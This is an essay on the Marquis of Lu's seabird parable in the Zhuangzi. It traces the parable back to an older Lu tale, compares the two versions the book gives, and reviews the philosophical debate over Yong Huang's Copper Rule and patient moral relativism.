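# The Marquis of Lu's seabird: caring for another by one's own values

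## The seabird at the gate of Lu: the record behind the parable

The seabird story is a parable in the *Zhuangzi*, a book of Chinese philosophy begun in the fourth century BCE. A seabird lands outside the capital of the state of Lu, and the ruler, the Marquis of Lu, receives it as an honoured guest. He offers it wine in his ancestral temple, has his musicians play ancient court music, and serves it the meat of an ox, a sheep and a pig. The bird looks about in a daze, eats and drinks nothing, and dies after three days, because the marquis fed it as he would feed himself rather than as one feeds a bird.

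The parable appears in chapter 18 of the book, with a second version in chapter 19. The Chinese Text Project's *Perfect Enjoyment* provides the chapter 18 text in Chinese with James Legge's English translation. In the last two decades, philosophers have drawn rules from the parable about how to treat people unlike oneself. The bird also appears in an earlier tale about Lu, in which a minister makes the mistake, a colleague corrects him at great length, and the bird's fate is never mentioned.

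### Lu and its rites

Lu lay in what is now western Shandong, with its capital at Qufu. It was a middling power, but its rulers had a very distinguished ancestry. *Tales From Lǔ and Qí*, by the translator Eric Henry, traces them to the Duke of Zhou, younger brother of the king who overthrew the Shang dynasty in 1045 BCE. According to the *Records of the Grand Historian*, the Han dynasty's official history, in the Chinese Text Project edition, the king died early and left a young heir, so the duke stayed at the royal court to govern for the boy and sent his own son, Bo Qin, to take up the fief. Confucius (551–479 BCE) came from Lu.

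The pedigree brought ritual privileges. According to the Han commentator Zheng Xuan, the grateful king let Lu make the suburban sacrifice to Heaven, a rite otherwise reserved for the king. The state's great temple honoured the Duke of Zhou, and the spirit tablets of Lu's dead rulers stood in a fixed order, with generations alternating between left and right.

People at court, or at least whoever wrote the tales, took this order very seriously. In one of the stories that Henry translates, a craftsman rebukes a duke for painting the pillars of his father's temple red. In another, a clan official objects because women have greeted the duke's bride with silk, a gift proper to men. In a third, the director of sacrifices moves Duke Xi's tablet above that of his predecessor, Duke Min, arguing that Xi was more illustrious. The director lives out his years, but fire consumes his coffin at his burial.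 Anyone who ordered a public sacrifice to a stray bird in this setting could expect criticism.

### The book and its Confucius

"Zhuangzi" means Master Zhuang, or Zhuang Zhou, who lived in the later fourth century BCE. He did not write the whole book that bears his name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi* entry traces the present text to Guo Xiang, a scholar who died in 312 CE. Guo worked from a collection of fifty-two chapters, which he considered a haphazard mix of possibly genuine and spurious material. He cut it to thirty-three chapters and sorted them into Inner Chapters (1–7), Outer Chapters (8–22) and Miscellaneous Chapters (23–33). He judged that only the Inner Chapters dated from Zhuang Zhou's lifetime. Both versions of the seabird story are in the Outer Chapters.

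Most scholars still side with Guo on this, and modern work on the book's doctrines has strengthened their case. A. C. Graham and others distinguish roughly four groups of writers behind the later chapters. Some were followers who kept close to the Inner Chapters. Others were egoists in the line of Yang Zhu, who ranked self-preservation above social duty. Graham's "primitivists" wanted a simple village life free of convention, and a last group of eclectics tried to combine every doctrine into one. These positions conflict with each other and with chapter 2, whose author treats human customs as one more product of nature, while the primitivists set nature and custom at odds. One person could have held all these views at different times, but several writers are the easier explanation. Even the Inner Chapters belong to Zhuang Zhou only by hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy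 points out. So the author of the seabird story is unknown and probably wrote after Zhuang Zhou.

Confucius tells the story to one of his disciples in chapter 18, but it is almost certainly not a saying of the historical Confucius. The *Zhuangzi* consists mainly of invented conversations, with speakers including butchers, birds, the wind and Zhuang Zhou himself. Confucius was a famous name, and the book uses him freely. In some of the Outer Chapters he is a pupil whom the sage Lao Dan talks down to, and in others, including this one, he voices the writer's own point. His speech about the bird is about as likely to be a transcript as the conversation a little earlier in chapter 18, in which a roadside skull visits Zhuang Zhou in a dream and turns down the offer of a new life.

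### Three days outside the east gate

The older tale comes from the *Guoyu*, or *Discourses of the States*, a collection of speeches and anecdotes from the courts of early China. Henry dates the collection to the fourth century BCE and lists its author as unknown. The tale is undated, but it directly follows one that he places in 629 BCE, which would put the bird's visit around the 620s.

A seabird named Yuanju settles outside the east gate of the Lu capital and stays for three days. Nobody now knows its species. Henry reports that the commentaries describe a large island bird, possibly a raptor or an albatross, that sailors used to judge their distance from shore. Zang Wenzhong, one of the state's leading ministers, tells the people of the capital to sacrifice to it. The tale gives no reason for the order, but two commentators of the third century CE, Wei Zhao and Du Yu, say that Zang did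 not recognise the bird and took it for a spirit.

Zang seems sensible in the other stories about him. During a famine in 666 BCE, he volunteered to go to the neighbouring state of Qi and brought back grain. In 629, when another state was handing out conquered land, he won more for Lu than any rival got, then asked that the humble innkeeper whose tip had made it possible be rewarded. Zhan Qin, an elder statesman better known as Liuxia Hui, objects to Zang's sacrifice.

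Zhan Qin begins with government and mentions the bird only at the end. He argues that sacrifice is one of the main institutions of the state, and that institutions make government work. The former kings therefore carefully chose who should receive sacrifices and made the list permanent. Adding any name to it without cause is, in his view, bad government.

He then states the rule for getting on the list. The sage kings granted sacrifices to five kinds of people:

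- those who gave the people laws or models to live by;
- those who died in the service of their duties;
- those whose labour settled the state;
- those who warded off great natural disasters;
- those who held off other great calamities.

Zhan Qin says no one else qualifies, and he gives a long list of examples, most of them legendary. A man named Zhu could make every grain and vegetable grow, and Qi of Zhou carried on his work, so people sacrifice to the spirit of millet. Hou Tu brought order to the nine provinces and became the spirit of the soil. Ming drowned while in charge of the waterways. Success was apparently not essential, since the Xia house still honours Gun, who was executed after he tried and failed to dam the great flood. It honours him at its suburban sacrifice alongside his son Yu, who finished the work. Zhan Qin then matches five grades of sacrifice to the ancestors of four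 royal houses, the last a rite of "requital" for descendants who kept up a founder's work.

Things that are not people can also qualify. The canon includes the sun, moon and stars, because people look up to them; the five phases of the earth, because things grow by them; and the famous mountains and marshes, because people take useful materials from them. Zhan Qin accepts honouring non-human things that have done something for people, but he objects to honouring the seabird because it has done nothing for them in its three days outside the gate.

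Zhan Qin turns to Zang only now, with two charges. One is that the sacrifice is not benevolent, or *ren*, the central Confucian virtue, which Henry translates as "empathy". Zhan Qin holds that a benevolent person weighs merit. He sees sacrifice as a return for services, so someone who sacrifices to a creature that has done none has forgotten what sacrifice is for. The complaint sounds strange to a modern reader, since Zang has been, if anything, too generous.

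Zhan Qin's other charge is that the sacrifice is unwise. A wise person, he says, knows how to deal with things, and Zang did not know what the seabird was. Ignorance alone would have been forgivable, but Zhan Qin condemns Zang for not knowing and being unable to ask (*bu zhi er bu neng wen*, in the wording of the Chinese Text Project's *Discourses of Lu*).

He ends by guessing that there may be some disaster at sea that year, since the birds and beasts of the wide waters always know how to escape trouble in time. On this view, the bird was sheltering in Lu and was neither a spirit nor an omen sent there.

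That year strong winds blew over the sea and the winter was warm. When Zang heard what Zhan Qin had said, he fully conceded ("I have indeed been at fault") and had the speech written out on three small scrolls to serve as a standard.

It is uncertain how much of this happened. The text was written some three centuries after the events, and it reads like a type of story common in the collection, in which an officer protests against an irregular act and later events prove him right. The Tang writer Liu Zongyuan wrote a "Refutation" of the *Discourses*, and Henry quotes his scorn for another Lu tale, in which fair judgements in lawsuits are supposed to win a battle. The convenient storms in this story deserve the same suspicion. Zang's apology is less typical, since in the stories of the painted pillars, the silk and the tablets, the person in the wrong ignores the advice.

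### Confucius on Zang's mistakes

A second early text, the *Zuozhuan*, confirms that Zang had a bad reputation for this sacrifice. It is a narrative history attached to the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, Lu's official chronicle. Its entry for the second year of Duke Wen (625 BCE) describes the promotion of Duke Xi's tablet in the great temple, which Zang Wenzhong had allowed. It then quotes Confucius as saying that Zang was unbenevolent in three things and unwise in three.

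The three unbenevolent acts were keeping Zhan Qin in a low post, abolishing six frontier barriers, and having the women of his household weave rush mats. Du Yu thinks the barriers had kept travelling merchants in check, though on a rival reading the verb means the opposite, and Zang set them up to tax travellers. Du Yu explains the weaving as a trade that deprived ordinary people of a living. The three unwise acts were making "empty vessels", permitting the reversed order of the tablets, and sacrificing to the Yuanju. Du Yu takes the "empty vessels" to be a sacred tortoise that Zang kept in a hall whose carved and painted decoration was above his rank.

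The passage mentions the bird in only three Chinese characters, *si Yuanju*, and leaves out the gate, the three days and the storm. Whoever wrote it expected readers to know the story. Zhan Qin had called the sacrifice both unbenevolent and unwise, but Confucius counts it only as unwise. He lists Zang's wrong to Zhan Qin, who had protested against the sacrifice, among the unbenevolent acts.

It is uncertain whether Confucius said any of this. He was born seventy-four years after the entry's date, and early writers attached his name to many judgments. The *Analects*, the main collection of his sayings, contains two of the same complaints, about Zhan Qin's low post and about the tortoise, but not the one about the seabird. Confucius doubts Zang's wisdom there too.

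### From sacrifice to banquet

The *Zhuangzi* never names the Yuanju, Zang Wenzhong or Zhan Qin, but the commentator Sima Biao identified its seabird with the Yuanju of the *Discourses* as early as the third century CE. The case for this rests on how much the two tales share, though each is only a few lines long. Both begin with a seabird (*hainiao*) that "stops" (*zhi*) on the outskirts of Lu. Both include a period of three days, and in both a person of high rank honours the bird in a way that makes no sense.

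The writer of chapter 18 changed nearly everything else. The ruler replaces a minister. The bird stays for three days in the *Discourses*, but here it dies after three days. The sacrifice becomes a banquet, though traces of the old rite remain, since the marquis holds it in his ancestral temple and the ox, sheep and pig are the standard animals of a grand sacrifice. This last change makes the new story possible, because a guest at a banquet has to eat, whereas the Yuanju could have ignored a sacrifice and flown off when the weather improved.

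The complaint is different in the version with the banquet. Zhan Qin thinks that Zang gave the bird too much. He cares about the canon of sacrifices and the people whose benefactors it honours, and never mentions the bird's comfort. In the *Zhuangzi* no one asks whether the bird has earned anything. The marquis's fault is that he gave it the wrong things, and the bird suffers for it, whereas in the *Discourses* the error wasted a rite and caused a minister some embarrassment. The two accounts come closest in Zhan Qin's second charge, that Zang did not know what he was dealing with and did not find out. Much the same could be said of the marquis, but the *Zhuangzi* does not put it in those words.

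That the parable borrowed from the *Discourses* is an inference. It is possible because chapter 18 is probably later than Zhuang Zhou and the *Discourses* may date from his lifetime, but the gap is narrow and neither text has a firm date. Both writers could also have drawn on a story that people in Lu had told for generations, and the passing mention in the *Zuozhuan* suggests that such a story was circulating. Either way, the writer of the parable very likely knew of a famous blunder over a seabird in Lu and expected some readers to know it too. This is only a guess, but Confucius may tell the story in the parable because he was already known for condemning the original blunder.

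## The two versions in the Zhuangzi

In chapter 18 of the *Zhuangzi*, Confucius is worried about his favourite disciple, Yan Hui, who has gone east to the state of Qi. Another disciple, Zigong, asks why he looks so unhappy, and Confucius tells the seabird story halfway through his answer. The parable is about looking after a creature unlike oneself, but in this conversation it is also about how to talk to a ruler.

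### Small bags and short ropes

Confucius begins with a saying he credits to Guan Zhong, chief minister of Qi in the seventh century BCE: a small bag cannot hold a big thing, and a short rope cannot draw water from a deep well. He thinks the same is true of people. A person's lot has a settled form and the body is suited to certain things (*ming you suo cheng er xing you suo shi* in the Chinese Text Project's text), and nobody can add to either or take anything away.

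Confucius fears that Yan Hui will forget this. Yan Hui will talk to the ruler of Qi about the dao, or way, of the sage-kings Yao, Shun and the Yellow Emperor, and then add the sayings of Suiren and Shennong, the mythical discoverers of fire and farming. The ruler will look inside himself for something that corresponds to these teachings and will not find it. He will fall into *huo*, which can mean confusion or doubt, and someone will die as a result.

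At the marquis's banquet, musicians play an ancient piece called the Nine Shao. The bird stares and grieves, and it "does not dare" (*bu gan*) to eat one slice or drink one cup. It is too frightened to eat, and nothing in the story suggests that the food would have poisoned it.

Confucius's diagnosis is *yi ji yang yang niao*, word for word "with self nourishment nourish bird". *Yang*, "nourish", occurs twice, first for what the marquis gives and then for the act of giving it. The alternative, *yi niao yang yang niao*, changes one word and means to nourish a bird with a bird's nourishment. The marquis wants to nourish the bird, and nobody accuses him of meanness or cruelty, but he does it by his own standard instead of the bird's.

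For Confucius, nourishing the bird by its own standard would mean letting it perch in the deep forest, roam the sandy flats, float on the rivers and lakes, eat small fish, fly and settle with its flock, and live as it pleases. Apart from the fish, the host would need to provide little and would mainly have to leave the bird alone. Confucius adds that the bird hates even the sound of human voices, so it would not want all that noise.

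He then says that if musicians played the Nine Shao and another ancient piece, the Xianchi, in the wilds around Lake Dongting, the birds would fly off, the beasts would run away and the fish would dive. Only the people would gather round to listen, so there is nothing wrong with the music itself. Chinese tradition credits the Nine Shao to Shun and the Xianchi to the Yellow Emperor, two of the kings whose ways Yan Hui is about to preach to the ruler of Qi. Playing the Nine Shao to the seabird is roughly like preaching those ways to the ruler.

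### Bodies and tastes

Confucius explains these reactions with another comparison, between fish, which live in water, and people, who die if they try to live there. "So they must differ from each other" (*gu bi xiang yu yi*), he says, and adds that their likes and dislikes differ (*qi haowu gu yi*).

The translators disagree about how the two halves connect. In James Legge's version, fish and people like different things because their constitutions differ. Burton Watson, in *The Complete Works of Zhuangzi* (2013), reverses this, so that creatures differ because their likes and dislikes differ. The Chinese is terse, but Legge's order makes better sense of the example, since disliking water is not what makes a man drown. Confucius also opens the speech with what the body is suited to and mentions tastes only later.

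Either way, the bird's constitution and its dislikes are both needed to explain its death. Its constitution suits it to forests, rivers and small fish, and its dislikes leave it not daring to eat at a noisy banquet. The order matters for anyone who wants to draw a rule from the story. If tastes come first, treating a creature well means finding out what it wants. If bodies come first, its wants are good but fallible evidence of what it needs.

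The speech ends with the ancient sages, who did not expect the same ability from everyone or give everyone the same task. Confucius sums up their practice in eight characters, *ming zhi yu shí, yi she yu shì*, meaning that names stop at the facts and what is right rests on what fits. On a plain reading, the first half warns against giving a thing a grander name than the facts support. A "banquet" that the guest cannot eat is a banquet only in name. The second half returns to *shì*, "fit", the word Confucius used of the body at the start. Just before its own version of the bird story, chapter 19 illustrates this kind of fit with everyday examples. A shoe fits when the foot forgets about it, and a belt fits when the waist does.

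A last phrase, *tiao da er fu chi*, praises the whole method. It is so obscure that translations differ. Legge renders it in terms of "universal adaptation" and "sure success", while Watson takes it to mean a command of reason supported by good fortune.

### Who dies in Qi?

Like the Marquis of Lu, Yan Hui offers something splendid in good faith to a recipient who cannot take it in. Brys (2024), in *Zhuangzi’s “Difference Stories” and Patient Moral Relativism*, argues that the parable is meant to explain why Yan Hui will fail. Just as the marquis mistakes a banquet for a way to entertain a seabird, Yan Hui mistakes a lecture on the sages for a way to reform a ruler. Brys concludes that the story contains no moral judgement of the marquis and shows that he chose a means that does not lead to his end.

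This fits the conversation with Zigong very well. It fits the closing lines less well, because they use *yi*, the ordinary word for what is right. Brys does not discuss those lines. Confucius may not be condemning the marquis, but he ends with a remark about what rightness depends on.

One part of the parallel is unclear, because translators differ on whose death Confucius expects in Qi. The Chinese has four characters, *ren huo ze si*, "a person is confused, then dies". Legge takes the confusion to be the ruler's suspicion of the speaker, whom the ruler will have put to death. In Watson's version the ruler becomes distraught, "and when a man becomes distraught, he kills." Brook Ziporyn, whose translation Brys uses, writes that such a man's confusion "is what brings doom", without specifying whose. Brys takes the danger to be Yan Hui's, but notes that on some interpretations Yan Hui will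 unintentionally kill the ruler, citing a collection of commentaries compiled by the thirteenth-century Daoist scholar Chu Boxiu.

There is a good case that the adviser is the one in danger, since the book mentions many advisers who died. Chapter 18 opens with a discussion that includes Wu Zixu, who kept warning the king of Wu about an attack from a neighbouring state until the king made him kill himself in 484 BCE. The narrator advises giving way when a ruler will not listen. In chapter 4, Yan Hui plans to reform a different ruler, and Confucius tells him that he will probably be executed. A reader who knew that scene would expect the same danger in Qi.

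The wording suggests that the ruler is the one who dies. He searches himself, finds nothing and becomes confused, and nothing in the Chinese marks a change of subject before the death. His death would also match the parable exactly, since the Marquis of Lu comes to no harm and the bird dies. Chapter 19 adds some support. There the teller worries that his listener will be startled and fall into *huo*. The listener is a penniless outcast who could not have anyone executed, so *huo* must mean the listener's own confusion.

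If Yan Hui is the one in danger, the lesson is largely prudence, since an adviser who misjudges his ruler may be executed. If the ruler is in danger, the lesson is about the harm a well-meant gift can do to its recipient, which is much closer to what modern readers find in the story. Brys does not think even this would amount to a moral theory. One would first have to show from other passages that the book condemns killing because it goes against something about the victim, such as the victim's nature or wishes.

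The ruler's death seems the better reading of the sentence, although it does require a man to die of a lecture.

### Bianzi's regret

The second version comes at the very end of chapter 19, *The Full Understanding of Life*, which the Chinese Text Project provides in Chinese and in Legge's English translation. A man named Sun Xiu goes to the gate of a teacher, Bian Qingzi (also called Bianzi), to complain about his luck. He says that nobody has ever faulted his conduct or his courage, yet his crops fail, his career in office has come to nothing, and his village and district have both thrown him out. He asks what he has done to offend Heaven.

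Bianzi answers by describing the perfect man, who forgets his own liver and gall, pays no attention to his eyes and ears, and wanders at ease beyond the dust of the world. Sun, he says, shows off his wisdom to startle the ignorant and goes about as if he were carrying the sun and moon. Bianzi tells him that he is lucky to have a whole body and not to be deaf, blind or lame, and that he should go away.

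After Sun leaves, Bianzi sits down, looks up at the sky and sighs, because he fears he has frightened the man into confusion. A disciple tries to console him. If Sun was right and Bianzi wrong, the disciple argues, then Sun will not be confused, because what is wrong cannot confuse what is right. If Sun was wrong and Bianzi right, then Sun was already confused when he arrived, and Bianzi is not to blame. "Not so," says Bianzi, and he tells the story of the bird.

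| | Chapter 18 | Chapter 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | Confucius, to Zigong | Bianzi, to a disciple |
| Occasion | Yan Hui is on his way to advise a ruler | Bianzi has just lectured Sun Xiu |
| Counterpart of the bird | The ruler of Qi | Sun Xiu |
| The bird's fate | It dies after three days | It will not eat or drink, and the story stops there |
| Closing images | Music at the lake, fish and people, the ancient sages | A mouse in a carriage, a quail with bells and drums |

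Bianzi's version omits the bird's death, which suits the occasion, because Confucius is predicting a disaster, whereas Bianzi regrets something he has just done and does not yet know how it will turn out. His version also omits the temple, the wine and the three days, but the diagnosis is almost word for word the same. He introduces it with "this is what is called", as if the phrase were already familiar. The writer of chapter 19 might have known the longer version, but both writers could have taken the phrase from somewhere else.

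The remedy is also shorter. Bianzi would put the bird in the deep forest, float it on the rivers and lakes, and feed it on *weiyi*. In chapter 18 that word describes the bird's easy way of living. It makes little sense as food, and Watson, who translates it as "snakes", notes that the text looks corrupt. Herbert Giles's older translation, *Chuang Tzu*, has the bird feed "at its ease on the plain", and Legge's is similar. A copyist probably left out the words for small fish and ran two phrases together. The same two characters name a marsh spirit earlier in chapter 19, but Bianzi presumably doesn't mean the spirit.

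### A man compared to a quail

Many readers take the seabird story as a plea for respecting difference. On this reading, what is good for birds differs from what is good for people, neither is the standard for judging the other, and a decent person treats each accordingly. The fish and the people of chapter 18 support this reading, since a fish's life in a river is not an inferior version of a human life.

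Bianzi's use of the story is much less flattering. He calls Sun Xiu a man of narrow understanding who has heard little. He says that telling such a man about the perfect man is bound to startle him, like driving a mouse about in a carriage or entertaining a quail with bells and drums. Bianzi thinks the teaching is too high for Sun, not that Sun has a different and equally good way of life.

Chapter 18 has some of this condescension as well. The speech there compares the ruler of Qi to the small bag and the rope too short to reach the water, both inadequate for their purpose. This is hard to reconcile with its comparison of fish and people, which treats them as merely different.

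Both ideas appear elsewhere in the book. In chapter 17, a great turtle describes the ocean to a frog in a caved-in well, and the frog is dumbfounded. The character who tells this story uses it to belittle a logician who cannot understand Zhuang Zhou. But the same chapter also compares animals without ranking any of them highest. A wildcat is better than a thoroughbred horse at catching rats, and an owl can catch fleas at night but cannot see a hill by day.

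The respectful reading therefore has support in the *Zhuangzi*, but the seabird story does not establish it. The two versions share a narrower claim, that a good thing can hurt someone who is unable to take it in. Bianzi adds that the giver is responsible for this harm. His disciple had assumed that the lecture could do no harm if it was true, but Bianzi judges it more like food, by its effect on the person who swallows it. He can believe all this and still look down on Sun.

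Both tellers say the bird should have had a forest and a lake, and chapter 18 adds small fish, but neither says what would suit the man the bird stands for. Confucius never suggests what Yan Hui might usefully say to the ruler of Qi, and Bianzi has nothing else to offer Sun Xiu.

### The officer of prayer and the pigs

In another scene in Chapter 19, a person works out what is good for an animal, this time correctly. An officer of prayer in dark ceremonial robes goes to the pigpen and asks the pigs why they should object to dying. He promises to fatten them for three months, then practise austerities for ten days, fast for three, spread out white rushes, and lay their shoulders and rumps on a carved stand. Surely, he says, they will agree to that.

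The officer would say, if he were planning for a pig, that it is better off eating bran and chaff in its pen. Yet he would gladly accept the same kind of bargain for himself, as long as he could have a carriage and an official's cap while he lived and a splendid hearse when he died. The scene ends with the question of why he and the pig should be so different. In Legge's translation the narrator asks this about the officer, and in Watson's the officer asks it about himself.

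The marquis's mistake was to assume that a bird would want what he wanted. The officer sees that the honours are worth nothing to a pig that has to die for them, and his mistake is to choose such honours for himself. In chapter 17, Zhuang Zhou makes the opposite choice. When two officials invite him to help govern the state of Chu, he asks them whether a sacred tortoise, three thousand years dead and kept in the king's ancestral temple, would rather be there or alive and dragging its tail in the mud. They say it would rather be in the mud, and Zhuang Zhou sends them away because he would too.

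Confucius says that the marquis fed the bird as he would feed himself, but the scene with the pigs casts doubt on whether the marquis knew how to feed himself. Chapter 18 opens by listing rich food and sweet music among the things that people chase. People all say that these things make them happy, but the narrator does not know whether this is really happiness. Chapter 19 opens with the warning that a person can have more than enough things and still leave the body unnourished. A person's own standard can be a poor guide even for that person. This is awkward for a rule like Yong Huang's Copper Rule, which tells people to treat others as those others wish to be treated, since the officer wishes for the carriage and the hearse.

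## Should others be treated as they wish? Yong Huang and his critics

Yong Huang, a philosopher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, proposed the Copper Rule in 2005 as a replacement for the Golden Rule. Under the Golden Rule, people should treat others as they would wish to be treated themselves, whereas under the Copper Rule they should treat others as those others would wish to be treated. The name "Silver Rule" was already in use for the negative form of the Golden Rule ("do not do to others what you would not have them do to you").

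Huang finds two mistaken assumptions in the Golden Rule. One is that people's needs and preferences are much the same, and the other is that whatever everyone desires is good. The Marquis of Lu makes the first mistake by following the Golden Rule exactly.

### The difference stories

Huang draws on the Confucian thinker Mencius as well as the *Zhuangzi*, but his main evidence is three "difference stories", including the one about the seabird. In another, which closes chapter 7 of the *Zhuangzi*, the emperors of the southern and northern seas often meet in the land of Hundun, emperor of the middle, who looks after them well. They want to return his kindness. They say that everyone has seven holes for seeing, hearing, eating and breathing, but Hundun has none, so they drill him one a day, and on the seventh day he dies.

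The remaining story comes from chapter 9. Horses by nature eat grass, drink from streams and prance about, until Bo Le arrives and says he is good at managing them. He brands, clips, bridles and pens them, then deprives them of food and water and makes them gallop. More than half die. The horses also learn to split the shafts, spit out the bit and gnaw through the reins.

Hundun's friends make the same mistake as the marquis, since they assume that what is good for everyone else must be good for him. Bo Le's mistake is different, and the Golden Rule would have prevented it. He would not want to be branded himself, and he is training the horses for human purposes, not sharing his pleasures with them. Only two of the three stories therefore count against the Golden Rule. Nobody asks Hundun what he wants, but he might have liked the idea of having eyes. The Copper Rule would then have permitted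 the drilling, which would still have killed him.

The stories also probably come from different writers. Chapter 7 is one of the Inner Chapters, chapter 18 is not, and scholars usually assign chapter 9 to the primitivists.

### From a rule to a kind of relativism

Huang later developed the Copper Rule into what he calls patient moral relativism, where "patient" means the recipient of an action. Relativists hold that an action is right or wrong only by someone's standard, usually that of the person acting (agent relativism) or the person judging (appraiser relativism). David Lyons argued that both have serious problems. In response, Huang (2018), in *Patient Moral Relativism in the Zhuangzi*, finds a third option in the *Zhuangzi*, which is to judge the action by the recipient's standard.

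Judging an act by the recipient's standard avoids problems with using the judge's or the agent's. Under the judge's standard, two onlookers with opposite standards can both be correct about the same act. Under the agent's standard, a sincere persecutor does nothing wrong. The recipient's standard gives one verdict when there is one recipient, and persecution counts as wrong because its victims can be expected to object. But most actions affect several people. A host who cooks for ten guests has ten standards to meet, and if the guests disagree, the same dinner is both right and wrong.

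Huang (2011), in *Respecting Different Ways of Life*, argues that the most important virtue in the *Zhuangzi* is respect for ways of life unlike one's own. Huang (2023), in *What's Wrong with Toleration?*, contrasts this respect with toleration. He argues that we can tolerate only what we object to, and that we have no reasonable objection to people merely because their religion, nationality or sexual orientation differs from ours. Respect in his sense extends beyond others as persons to how they live, and includes helping them live that way when they need help. The marquis respected the bird as a guest but did not respect its way of life.

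### Rational desires

A plain objection to the Copper Rule is that people sometimes want things that are bad for them because they are drugged or misinformed. Huang replies that only "rational desires" count. As Brys reports, a desire is rational in this sense when it meets three conditions:

1. the person knows of other things to desire;
2. the person can reason well enough to compare them;
3. the desire rests on that knowledge and reasoning.

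This deals with the drugged patient, who fails the second condition, and the misinformed one, who may fail the first. It is less effective against foolish desires. The officer of prayer in chapter 19 would accept an early death for a carriage and a splendid hearse, but he probably meets all three conditions, since he knows that he could live otherwise and can compare the two lives.

The seabird has no rational desires in Huang's sense. It can dislike a banquet, and perhaps it can prefer a river to a temple, but nothing suggests that it weighs the alternatives and reaches a considered judgement. Restricting the Copper Rule to rational desires therefore answers the objection about the drugged patient, but it also excludes the bird that inspired the rule.

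### Can the Golden Rule be saved?

Suppose the marquis had considered what he would want from a host whose tastes were nothing like his own. He would presumably want the host to find out what suited him. If he then treated the bird the same way, he would find out what suited it and take it back to the water. On this defence, the marquis applied the Golden Rule badly, and the rule does not need to be replaced.

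The American philosopher Marcus Singer defended the Golden Rule in roughly this way. He distinguished the particular things I would like others to do for me from the general way I would like them to treat me. I want others to take account of my interests and wishes, which may differ from theirs, so I owe them the same consideration. R. M. Hare reached a similar result by asking people to imagine themselves in the other's position with the other's likes and dislikes. Alan Gewirth replaced the agent's wishes with what the agent could rationally claim. Huang examined all three proposals in 2005 and concluded that none saves the rule.

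Singer's version also saves the seabird, since both rules would have the marquis let it live on a lake. But Singer's starts from my own wish for consideration, so a host who sincerely wanted everyone, himself included, to get the same banquet regardless of taste would have no reason to change the menu. The Copper Rule would give him a reason. On the other hand, Huang needs to explain why another person's wishes should bind me at all, and the obvious explanation is that I would want mine to count.

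So the defence largely succeeds, though the Copper Rule is much harder to misapply in the marquis's way, which is an advantage in a rule meant for everyday use.

### Four cases

Four cases make the rules easier to compare. The first is the seabird. In the second, a human guest of the marquis asks for plain rice and a quiet evening. In the third, a patient who refused an operation after careful thought agrees to it under the influence of a drug. In the fourth, a thief who has thought about punishment would prefer to avoid it. The table uses the Golden Rule without Singer's repair and covers only the wishes or nature of the person or animal named.

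| | Golden Rule | Copper Rule | Copper Rule, rational desires only | Recipient's nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabird | Hold the banquet | Let it go | No answer | Let it go |
| Human guest | Serve meat and music | Serve rice | Serve rice | Unclear |
| Drugged patient | Operate if the surgeon would want it | Operate | Do not operate | Operate if it will make her well |
| Thief | Do not punish | Do not punish | Do not punish | Probably do not punish |

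The last column is there because, as Brys points out, Huang sometimes uses the recipient's nature as the standard instead of their desires. That standard would cover the seabird again. But nature and desire conflict in the case of the patient, whose body may need the operation she refused with a clear head. One could use nature for animals and rational desire for people, but that would be two rules, and the seabird would illustrate only the one about animals.

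Knowing human nature does little to help a host treat this guest well. Confucius says in chapter 18 that people gather round to hear the ancient music, so a host who relied on human nature would expect this guest to enjoy it too. The host would do better to ask, but even asking depends on shared customs, since both sides have to know what a host may offer and what a guest may decently refuse. *From Regulative Principles to the Constitutive Rules of Ritual* (2026) develops a criticism of this kind. It contrasts general principles like the Copper Rule with constitutive rules, which make a practice what it is, as the rules of chess do for chess. It concludes that general principles cannot guide people without ritual practices and the rules that constitute them. This seems right about dinner parties, but it leaves open what to do with a guest who, like the seabird, shares none of the host's rituals.

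The thief is the hardest case, because he goes free under every column of the table. Kant had already complained that a criminal could use the Golden Rule to argue with the judge. Under the Copper Rule the criminal has an even better argument, since he no longer has to ask what the judge would want. His desire to stay out of prison may also be rational.

The natural reply is that the thief is not the only person affected. In his 2005 paper, Huang considers the related problem of what to do when someone asks you to kill a third person, the person asking, or yourself. He thinks the answers follow from the Copper Rule without special exceptions. The reasoning is simple at least for the third person, who is also a recipient of the act and does not wish to die. Releasing the thief likewise affects his past and future victims. But the thief wants to be free and his victims want him locked up, and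 the Copper Rule contains no method for choosing between them. That method would have to come from somewhere else, such as a theory of rights or fairness.

### Lady Li and the exchange with Jianping Hu

In *Is Zhuangzi a Patient Relativist?* (2022), Jianping Hu argued against Huang that patient relativism is problematic in itself and that the *Zhuangzi* does not teach it. Huang replied in the same volume of *Philosophy East and West*, and Hu then wrote a rejoinder.

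Huang's reply addresses a story from chapter 2 that seems to be a problem for his view. Lady Li, the daughter of a border guard, is captured and weeps until her collar is soaked. Once she is sharing the king's bed and eating fine meat in the palace, she regrets her tears. Her captors wronged her by the standard she held when they took her, but apparently did her a favour by the one she held later.

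Huang answers that the passage "is not about how we should treat people". He reads it as an analogy in which her old home stands for life and the palace for death. This is a convincing reading of chapter 2, because the speaker asks just before the story whether hating death is a mistake, and just after it whether the dead regret having clung to life.

Lady Li's case remains awkward for Huang's theory. When she wept, she knew nothing of life in the palace, so her wish to stay at home arguably failed his first condition, and her captors could have said that it did not count. A restriction meant to protect a confused patient should not give kidnappers an excuse, so Huang would need to explain why an uninformed refusal still counts when an uninformed request does not.

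### Brys's objection

The next challenge was about the difference stories themselves. *Ethics in the Zhuangzi* (Huang and Xiangnong Hu 2024) contains six debates between critics and the scholars they criticise. In one, Waldemar Brys argues against patient moral relativism, and Huang's response follows.

Brys first distinguishes a standard of rightness, which states what makes an action right, from a way of deciding, which is a procedure for choosing what to do. A procedure can work well for reasons that are not part of it. For example, a doctor might do well to ask patients what they want because patients usually know where it hurts, even if what makes a treatment right is that it cures them. Huang's statements of his view cover both a standard and a procedure. So even if the seabird story did advise people to consider the recipient, it would not follow that the recipient's standard makes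 an action right.

The bird's death does not settle the matter either, because harm alone does not prove wrongdoing. Punishment harms criminals, and many people think it right. A charge of wrongdoing also needs a moral judgement of the marquis. Brys finds only advice about means in both the bird's story and Confucius's worry about Yan Hui, like telling someone that a hammer is the wrong tool for driving a screw.

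Brys then uses the story of Lady Li to argue against Huang. He says that in her story someone comes to harm, nobody passes moral judgement, and the context gives the story a non-moral point. Huang agrees that her story is not evidence for patient relativism. Brys argues that the seabird story has the same three features, so Huang should accept that it is not evidence either.

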